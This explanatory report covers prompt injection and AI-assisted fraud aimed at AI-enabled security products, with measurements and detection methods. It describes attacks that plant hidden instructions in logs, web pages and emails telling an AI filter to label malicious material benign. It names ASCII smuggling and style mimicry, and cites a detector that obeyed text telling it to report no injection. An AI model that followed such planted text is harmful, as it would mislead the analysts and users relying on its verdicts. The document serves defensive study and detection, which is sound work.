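# Detecting prompt injection and AI-made social engineering in security products that use AI

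## What are these attacks, and where do they meet a security product?

An AI-enabled security product uses a language model, or another learned model, to read material and help produce a verdict, a summary or a response. The material may be an incoming email, the web page behind a link, a suspicious file or a company's server logs. Much of the work is triage, the first sorting of alerts, messages or files into harmless, suspicious and malicious. Much of it happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation's logs and alerts and respond to attacks. Analysts there spend a good part of the day reading evidence from many sources and writing short judgements about it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench among the assistants that now do some of that reading.

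Attackers have responded to these products in two ways. Some use prompt injection, planting text in an email or a log that makes the model follow their instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Others use synthetic social engineering, which means deceiving people with AI-made text, voice, images or video, such as a fraudulent message, an imitation of the boss's voice or a fake video call. A security product has to look for both, but prompt injection is harder to detect because a detector that reads the attack is exposed to it.

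### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The operator, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, writes standing instructions, such as to sort each email into one of three classes and give a reason. The product's software joins those instructions to the email and passes them to the model as a single sequence. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which proposed the name "prompt injection", described programs that appended a visitor's text to a prewritten prompt. It discussed an example by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to disregard the translation request, and the model followed that order.

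Developers of modern models use role tags to label each stretch of text as the operator's, the user's, the model's own or material fetched from outside. Training is supposed to give each label a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether the tags have the intended effect inside models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from differences in the activations caused by the tags.

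They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. When the model's written-out reasoning had its proper tag, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as coming from the user. The tag therefore had almost no effect when the writing style suggested a different source, and an attacker controls the style. This result comes from one conversation in one small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

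Some older technologies had this problem too and solved it. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares prompt injection to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. In the 1980s the telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. In SQL injection, a visitor types text into a web form, the site pastes it into a database command, and carefully placed punctuation makes the text part of the command. Programmers prevent this in a similar way, with parameterised queries, which fix the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database can treat the text only as data.

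Nobody has found the equivalent for language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language, unlike a database, has no grammar that separates commands from data. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. It advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and not using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

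There is also a proof, with conditions attached. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representation of it. If each source is equally likely, the lowest error rate that any method can reach is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

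Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. The two kinds always overlap at the model's input, because the word "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Untrusted text also feeds into the computation that determines what the model does, and training can cover only finitely many ways of encoding a message. Pant and colleagues conclude from this that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

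For deeper layers of the network, where each token's representation has absorbed its context, the proof assumes the overlap instead of deriving it, though the gardening experiment is some evidence that the assumption holds. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often attacks work. It also doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let ordinary software outside the model decide which actions to allow. Relying on outside software helps a security product less than it helps most products, because although that software can decide whether the model may delete a mailbox, a model whose job is to judge an email has to base its judgement on reading the email.

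Prompt injection was still unsolved as of June 2026. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security nonprofit OWASP, told a London audience that models still have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for instructions and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Direct and indirect injection

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's main user, who types in the instructions. Goodside's translation trick is an example. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who does not use the application but controls something the model will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The user,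 here the recruiter, is often the victim. A hidden instruction, in this sense, is the injected text, whether it is invisible to people or just placed where they are unlikely to look.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues observed that products had begun to fetch web pages and documents and feed them to the model, so anyone who could write such a page could also write to the model. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. The team demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. In the Edge browser, where the chat could read the page the user had open, instructions on the page worked even when they were invisible.

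Their list of delivery routes already included emails that an automated spam detector would process. The effects they described included false summaries of documents and of other people's emails, data theft, and making the model useless to its owner. Indirect injection is nearly the only case that matters for security products, because an attacker seldom has an account on the victim's security software but can always send the victim something to examine.

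### One web request on its way to an analyst

Suppose someone tries an SQL injection on a shop's website by putting a fragment of a database command in the address of a request. The web server responds and writes one line to its access log. The table follows Apache's widely used "combined" log format.

| Field in the log line | What it holds | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Client address | Network address the request came from | Server, from the connection |
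| Username | Name offered at a login, if any | **Attacker**, when the login failed |
| Time | When the request arrived | Server |
| Request line | Method, page address and any query | **Attacker** |
| Status code | Whether the request succeeded | Server |
| Size | Bytes sent back | Server |
| Referrer | Page the visitor supposedly came from | **Attacker** |
| User agent | Browser the visitor supposedly uses | **Attacker** |

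The server does not check whether the attacker's entries are true. Red Hat's *LogFormat* documentation describes the request line as recorded "exactly as it came from the browser or client", and the Apache manual that Debian distributes warns that logs may hold text supplied directly by the client. Tenable's *CVE-2001-1556*, a vulnerability record from 2001, describes how visitors could put control characters into Apache logs to hide their requests from an administrator who viewed the file with ordinary Unix programs.

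The line goes from the log file to a central store that collects records from across the organisation. When an alert later fires, or an analyst asks about the past hour, the product retrieves a batch of lines and places them in the prompt below the operator's instructions, so the model receives the attacker's words and the operator's in one sequence. The model then labels the events, summarises them or recommends a response. The analyst reads a fluent paragraph that appears to be the product's own words and doesn't show which phrases came from the attacker, and may never open the raw line.

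This attack requires little access or knowledge. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who has no password and no access to the internal network, and who knows that there is a language model somewhere downstream but not the exact prompt. The attacker only has to send a request to deliver the injection, because the server logs every request by design. The attack can work even if the model has no power to act, since a label of "benign" or a summary that leaves out the intrusion can delay the response by itself. The product cannot simply drop the fields that the attacker wrote, because the request line contains the evidence of the SQL injection.

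A log line is a fairly mild case, since the attacker controls four of its eight fields. The sender of an email writes nearly everything the recipient sees and some things the recipient doesn't. A malware sample is entirely the attacker's work.

### Guard and target

A security product can be a guard against these attacks or a target of them. As a guard, it screens material for someone else. An email filter protects employees, for example, and a newer kind of filter between an AI agent and the web tries to catch injected instructions before they reach the agent. As a target, the product reads material that the attacker wrote to mislead it.

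Most products that use a language model are in both positions at once, so a missed attack may be the result of the attacker's own instructions. Spam filters have always let some bad messages through, but senders could only guess which ones. If the filter follows instructions, a sender can try asking it to let a message through. Willison's 2022 post includes an example from Marco Buono in which a model was prompted to report whether a prompt injection had taken place. The text under inspection contained a request addressed to the detector, which complied by reporting that nothing had happened.

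A product's exposure depends on its design. A small classifier that turns a message into a single score has no instructions to override, though an attacker may still look for wording it misjudges. A general-purpose model that writes explanations and calls tools gives an attacker much more to target. NIST adds that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case the detector adds less protection than it appears to.

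### Attacks on people

Most of the deceptions that AI now assists are older than language models. In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get a password, a payment or a click. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive or a supplier, sometimes using that person's real mailbox, and asks an employee to send money. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in the same voice. Deepfake video appears to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't, and can be generated live during a call.

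Criminals combine AI-generated text with cloned voices. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* describes business email compromise in which a text generator writes a fake email from the chief executive with wire instructions, and a cloned voice backs it up by phone.

Phishing and business email compromise pose different problems for a detector. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 191,561 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and spoofing, with losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 each. Business email compromise drew 24,768 complaints but cost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each. A filter that catches nearly all phishing could therefore still miss the messages that cost the most. Across all crime types, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These figures are rough because victims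 cannot always tell whether AI was involved.

Prompt injection and social engineering have also grown more alike. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections seen in practice now resemble a con artist's email more than a crude command to ignore previous instructions. They give a plausible business context and claim that someone has already authorised the request. Detecting one is then much like detecting a lie, often without the background needed to check it.

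### Four measures

Invented counts make the usual measures easier to tell apart. Say that a filter examines 10,000 emails, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The **detection rate** is the share of real attacks that the filter flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are real attacks (90 out of 189, or about 48%). Although the filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless emails, more than half of its alerts are false, and its precision would fall further if attacks were rarer.

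The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that have the attacker's intended effect, so it depends on which effect a study counts. In this example, the rate is 10% if success means getting past the filter. If success means that the recipient gives up a password, and four of the ten recipients do, the rate is 4%. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and counted an attack as successful when the model labelled a malicious log entry benign. They report a rate of 68% for one type of planted text, or 82 of 120 entries. The test included no analysts, so it did not measure whether they would have been fooled or noticed the error.

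## How common are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Nobody has measured what share of all email, web pages or logs contains prompt injection, or how much fraud relies on AI-made text. The few partial counts come mostly from companies that sell protection against these attacks. They suggest that injected instructions exist on the public web but are rare and mostly amateurish. In email, nearly all the hidden text aimed at AI filters is harmless padding with no instructions in it. AI-written text is far more common in malicious email than injected instructions are, though estimates of its share in 2025 range from under 5% to more than half.

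### Instructions planted on web pages

Web pages are easier to count than emails or logs because anyone can download a large archive of them. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly static sites such as blogs and forums. The search had three steps:

1. Software picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
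2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether it belonged to the page or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the first hits were harmless, because researchers and security companies often quote attackers' phrases when they write about prompt injection. A security product that searches for those phrases will also flag harmless text. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani notes that a phrase looks identical in an attack and in an article explaining the attack. The two can be told apart by context, such as whether the page hides the text and whether the text addresses a model or illustrates a point for readers.

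Most of what remained after Google's filtering fell into six groups. Some site owners played pranks, like telling AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Others gave assistants helpful guidance on summarising the page, promoted their own business, or tried to keep AI crawlers away (one sent them to a page that never finishes loading). Google labelled only the other two groups malicious, which were attempts to steal data and to make an assistant delete the user's files. Even these mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

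Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also differ in size and in the pages they include, which could account for some of the change. Readers can reasonably take the figure as a sign of growing interest, but not as the basis for a forecast.

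Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), who had no security product to sell, give absolute numbers in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). After grouping similar matches and inspecting them by hand, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, so the phrase search alone had a precision of about 43%. The injections appeared on about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

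Site operators had written 81% of these injections themselves, often in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Another 18% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job postings. Only 2% were in comments and other contributions from users, though these were spread over 81 hosts. This last group is relevant to the risk of attackers planting text on reputable sites.

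Khodayari and colleagues also used two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They classified every injection by its apparent purpose or purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
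| Override the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Much of this comes from disputes between website owners and the companies that scrape their sites. The most common template, used 3,504 times, is a request for random numbers. A website owner might well use it to spoil a scraper's data, but it wouldn't help a phisher.

The team then tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models included open-weight ones from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and closed ones such as GPT. The injection was followed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models reading plain text and 0.6% for the closed models across all formats. In another 13% of runs the model gave no usable answer, mainly because the page was too long for it. In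 six runs the model flagged the injection but still followed it. The low success rate is weak evidence about security products, because the attacks were mostly static and summarising a page is a different task from judging whether it is dangerous.

### Why a phrase search gives a lower bound

A search for known phrases cannot find an injection that uses other words. Khodayari and colleagues say their search would also have missed, among other things, most text in other languages, encoded text, instructions inside images and pages behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents, in which case an archive's crawler would receive the clean version. These searches probably miss the most capable attackers' injections most often. OpenAI has observed that effective injections now resemble a con artist's email, which suggests that many contain no telltale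 phrase.

The method also affects what kind of injection seems typical. The team's list contained many commands that openly tell a model to drop its task, so the team was bound to find injections of that kind. They made up 99% of the confirmed cases.

The 12,075 is therefore a lower bound on injected text in the part of the web the team searched, but there may be fewer attacks than that, because the count includes thousands of copyright notices and tests for bots.

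Security companies' lists are more alarming, partly because they collect the worst examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes twelve cases. Of all the injections the company detected, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. The report doesn't give the total, so the number of cases behind each percentage is unknown. In the report, 37.8% of injections were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% were invisible to a human visitor. The two teams drew their samples differently, and neither sample represents the web as a whole.

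Apart from those twelve, Palo Alto Networks describes a case that comes close to an attack on a security product. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Whoever made the page hid the text in several ways and labelled each one in the code. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past a real ad-checking system.

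Sewani reports ten injections, which Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. They include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal and a request for a secret key. Others do not look like serious attacks, such as a request for a poem about corn. Palo Alto Networks also lists the PayPal page, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice.

Sewani thinks that identical templates on different sites suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases, but concluded that their data did not show coordination. People copying lines from one another's websites would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

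### Hidden text in email

Email matters more than web pages to most security products, but outsiders don't have access to most inboxes, so nearly all counts of attacks in email come from companies that filter it. The best-known figure, that under 1% of traffic contains hidden text meant to fool AI filters, comes from a misreading.

In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime Security, described two scam emails with long passages hidden from the recipient. One contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter at a font size of zero. The other had a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would mistake the whole message for a newsletter or a piece of fiction. Bertiger and Wescott say they see this kind of prompt injection most often. Their report's figure of "less than 1%" refers to the blunt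 commands to ignore instructions that make headlines. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* applied the figure to the hidden newsletters and stories instead, and described it as a share of "seen traffic".

Sublime didn't state in its report what the 1% is a share of. A month later, its *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime sees are attempts to win a harmless verdict. The 1% is therefore probably a share of injections, not of all email. IT Brew quotes Wescott as having seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the padding in one week, which is the closest figure to an absolute count.

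Newsletter text used as padding may mislead a model, but it contains no instructions, so it falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection. *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, from Mimecast, another email-security vendor, argues that the industry now uses "prompt injection" for almost any hidden character. Spammers hid innocent text in emails long before language models existed, to dilute the suspicious words that older filters counted. Mimecast also points out that legitimate email often contains hidden text, for example in templates and accessibility markup, so not every email with hidden text can be counted as an attack.

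The largest number in this area comes from Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), which reports more than a million phishing emails between April and mid-July 2026. The emails offered expiring rewards or gift cards and were padded with hidden stories and notes full of words like "puppy" and "book". Barracuda, which sells email filtering, presents the padding as a way to confuse AI tools. It may be, but the emails described contain no instructions to a model. Barracuda does not say how much mail it examined or how many of the million emails got through.

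A campaign can send a million emails and still rarely reach any one defender. In July, *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026), written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, described a client's phishing message that seemed to use padding to evade AI-based detection. Kopriva introduced the message as a little out of the ordinary.

Some malicious emails do contain instructions to AI. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, found by the security company StrongestLayer, with hidden text telling an "LLM" to classify the message as benign. In the subtler campaign that Scholten and Filar describe, the sender placed text disguised as data from the user's browser below an ordinary lure about a shared document. Part of this text was written in the voice of an AI assistant explaining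 how it works. The small model in Ye and colleagues' gardening experiment responded far more to a passage's style than to its tag, which suggests why someone would try this. Sublime's product flagged the campaign's emails.

Sublime's two reports describe messages that its product caught. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had not seen the padding succeed, but a filter usually leaves no record of its failures. The vendor learns of a miss only if a customer reports the message or someone investigates a theft. Vendors' case reports can show that senders are trying these methods, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the methods succeed.

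### How much malicious mail does AI write?

An email doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote it, so every estimate depends on indirect signs. In the most careful study, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda used Barracuda's data to estimate that language models had generated at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025.

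The researchers ran a detector of AI-written text over several years of mail. As Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains, they assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anything the detector flagged in that older mail was therefore a false positive, which gave them its false-positive rate. If $f$ is the share of recent mail that a detector flags, $q$ its false-positive rate and $d$ its detection rate, then the true AI-written share is

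$$p = \frac{f - q}{d - q}$$

Old mail can be used to measure the detector's false-positive rate, $q$, but not the share of AI-written mail it catches, $d$. Suppose a detector flags 51% of recent mail and 1% of old mail. If it catches all AI-written mail, the true share is about 50.5%. If it catches only 80%, the true share is about 63%. Assuming that a detector misses nothing therefore gives a conservative estimate of the AI-written share, provided that it flags human-written mail no more often in 2025 than it did in 2022.

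Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author, Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. A high share of AI writing therefore doesn't mean that the scams are new.

The *Phishing Trends Report* from Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, puts the AI-generated share of the threats that users reported at 1% to 4% until December 2025, when it jumped to 56%. The share fell to 40% in January 2026. The two estimates for April 2025 are therefore 51% of spam and under 5% of reported phishing.

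The two studies looked at different mail and used different signs of AI generation. Hoxhunt's emails had mostly passed a filter before an employee reported them. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* reports that Hoxhunt's signs included descriptive comments in an email's HTML code, like those a model adds when it writes a page. A count based on these comments would miss criminals who use a model only for the wording or who delete the comments. A few large campaigns built on the same AI-written template could have produced the December jump, which is too sudden to mean that half of all phishers started using AI within a month.

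ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that Kaseya, a vendor that publishes an annual report on email security, pointed to industry research with an even higher figure of 83%. These numbers come from different samples and tests for authorship, so they don't form a trend, and averaging them would be meaningless.

### A year of incident cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* examines security incidents instead of messages. Sophos monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks, and between July 2025 and June 2026 its staff tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Sophos reviewed each case and found that only 34 were hostile. In 25 cases a harmless AI tool for programmers had set off an alarm, and in the other 27 an AI-related keyword appeared only by chance. Counting every tagged case as an AI attack would have made the total about two and a half times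 as high.

Sophos added four cases that its analysts had identified separately, bringing the confirmed total to 38. In 30 of these, criminals had passed off malware as AI software, and 26 cases abused the name of Anthropic's Claude. A typical victim searched for an AI coding tool, landed on a fake site and followed its installation instructions. Sophos classes only three of the 38 as attackers using AI themselves, and the evidence for one of those is circumstantial. The tag had found none of these three, which were all among the four that Sophos added.

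Sophos describes no prompt injection against a security product in any of the 38 cases. Sophos sells the monitoring service, so it has an interest in concluding that existing defences cope well, but its review still shows how much a count can shrink when someone reads the files. The review doesn't measure how common AI-written phishing is, because analysts have no reason to tag an ordinary-looking email that a model wrote.

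## How does a filter find an instruction hidden in an email or web page?

A filter can compare the text a person would see with the text a model would read, search for known phrases, run a small trained classifier, use a large language model to classify the text, or examine the internal signals of the model that reads it. The first two methods need very little computation, so a product that combines methods would normally start with them and use the more demanding ones only on material still in doubt. In an October 2026 test on injections taken mostly from real web pages, a purpose-built classifier caught 92% to 98% of them. GPT-5.5 caught about as many but flagged a fifth of the harmless pages.

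### What a person sees and what a model reads

An email program draws a message on the screen from a file of text and formatting code. A model often receives the text straight from that file, including words that the formatting makes invisible, such as letters of size zero or white letters on a white background. A filter can search the code for such formatting. It can also take a picture of the displayed message, extract the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare them with the underlying text. This second method takes more computing.

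A mismatch alone is weak evidence of an injection because, as Mimecast pointed out, legitimate newsletters are full of hidden text. The comparison also misses instructions in plain view, and it's unclear how common those are. Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections on the web were invisible to visitors. In *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of 38,675 attacked web pages by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), 86% of injections are in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts, shared documents or messages, and only 586 are classed as hidden text. But the team required each injection to appear in a screenshot as well as in the page's code, and moved those that didn't, so the collection probably has too few invisible ones.

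Some text is invisible whatever its formatting. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has a block of 128 "tag" positions that includes copies of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. These copies were meant for labelling the language of a text and are now little used. Most programs display nothing for them, but a model that receives the raw text can decode them. Security researchers call hiding a message this way "ASCII smuggling".

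Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in fraudulent emails. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000 and included a fake reply chain. They also carried an instruction for any AI agent reading the mailbox, written in tag characters inside an invisible page element. A filter could detect such an email by looking for either the tag characters or the invisible element. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda has also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

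### Microsoft's search for invisible characters

Almost nobody types tag characters, so looking for them seems like an easy job for a filter. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes Microsoft's attempt. The company's researchers wrote a signature, a rule that flags any message containing a given pattern. The first version flagged every message with a character from the tag block.

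The signature kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode has no single character for these flags. The Welsh one is encoded as a plain black flag, followed by invisible tag letters spelling "gbwls" and an invisible end marker. Software that supports the sequence displays the Welsh flag, but the signature treated the invisible letters as a smuggled message. The researchers excluded the three flags. Most of the remaining matches were also harmless, and came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding messages with smuggled text.

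The signature flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's telemetry shows between 1 million and 2.37 million hits per weekday in the first phase and almost none at weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. Volume had fallen by about 80% by late March, and the high-volume phase ended after 15 May. About 96% of the flagged volume came from finance-themed sender domains, 148 of which were used on the first day.

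The researchers opened a sample of the flagged messages and found no instructions to an AI. Counting these messages as prompt injections would have made the attack look widespread. The sender had put a single invisible character in the middle of words like "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would miss it, while the recipient saw nothing odd. The character could also confuse a trained classifier, because the model may split the broken word into unfamiliar tokens. The messages were ordinary phishing about business loans, from a campaign that started before it adopted the trick and continued after dropping it.

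The trick achieved little against Microsoft, which reports that other layers of its own product, such as sender reputation and trained spam models, flagged over 99% of the messages. Kochavi and Wolstencroft recommend removing invisible characters before a filter searches for words or an AI assistant reads the text. They also recommend treating the characters as a warning sign, since ordinary mail rarely contains them apart from the flags. A filter that does both has to record the characters before deleting them.

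### Known phrases

Once the text is clean, a filter can search it for wording that attackers are known to use. This search is fast and easy to explain to a customer. But it also flags text that only quotes an attack, as Google found on the web, and it misses attacks that use other wording.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) introduces prompt-shield, an open-source detector, and tests its phrase rules on 8,276 attack prompts from three published test sets that were not used in writing the rules. The rules caught about 92% of explicit commands to override earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which contain no such command. The overall catch rates for the three sets were 55%, 64% and 85%, so the mix of attacks in a test can affect the result as much as the detector does.

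Looser matching helps somewhat. Munirathinam compared word sequences using a method biologists use to line up similar stretches of DNA, so that a synonym or an extra word no longer breaks the match. On a fourth test set, this raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378, which is still poor. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. The false-positive rate also rose, from 0.9% to 3.8%, on 339 harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

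Another prompt-shield detector looks for a sudden change in writing style, which might mark the place where someone inserted text. It had a perfect F1 score on documents that Munirathinam had generated for the test, but scored zero on 50 new business documents. Together, the phrase rules and the two newer detectors caught 22 of the 30 new documents that contained an injection.

### Trained classifiers

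A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score, so it doesn't need to match an exact phrase. Small classifiers run quickly on cheap hardware. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two that anyone can download: an 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from ProtectAI, both released in 2024. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random text containing an attack above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

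Prompt Guard averaged 0.92 and ProtectAI's detector 0.95, but both scored much lower on some kinds of text. Prompt Guard fell to 0.77 on text that a model was meant to label as positive or negative in tone. ProtectAI's detector had an F1 score of 0.50 on text to be summarised, where the injection was a small part of a long passage. Security products process many long email threads and documents, so a good score on short prompts is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on them.

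Training examples can also teach a classifier the wrong thing. Web pages contain many innocent instructions, such as button labels and help text. If the attacked examples come from one kind of site and the harmless ones from another, the classifier may learn to recognise the site. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by making a clean twin of every attacked page, identical except for the injection. They then trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, to minimise

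$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1)+\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\left(m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score, $x^+$ is the attacked page and $x^-$ is its clean twin. The bracketed term is a standard penalty for putting either page in the wrong class. The last term adds a penalty that shrinks as the attacked page's score rises relative to its twin's. The desired gap is $m$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this term. Since the two pages differ only in the injection, the detector can widen the gap only by responding to it.

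The detector scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the whole page. A short injection at the end of a long document therefore counts as much as one at the top. Screening costs about $0.18 per thousand pages on a rented processor.

### A second model as judge

A product can also send the text to a general-purpose language model, along with a description of prompt injection and the question of whether the text contains any. This method needs no training data, and the model can explain its answer. The method costs much more, about $19 to $181 per thousand pages for the frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested.

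Chen and colleagues gave the same detection prompt to sixteen models, using 18,350 pages, half of which contained an attack. Each page came in three text versions: HTML, Markdown (a simpler text format) and the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers). Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate. The detection rates were calculated from the accuracy, F1 scores and false-positive rates that they published.

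| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% |

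Most of the general-purpose models in the table catch nearly all the injections but raise far too many false alarms. Opus 5.5 raises few false alarms but misses too many injections. Even at a 4% false-positive rate, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks if attacks were as rare in a product's traffic as they appear to be on the web. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so a product using it would need a rule for interpreting refusals.

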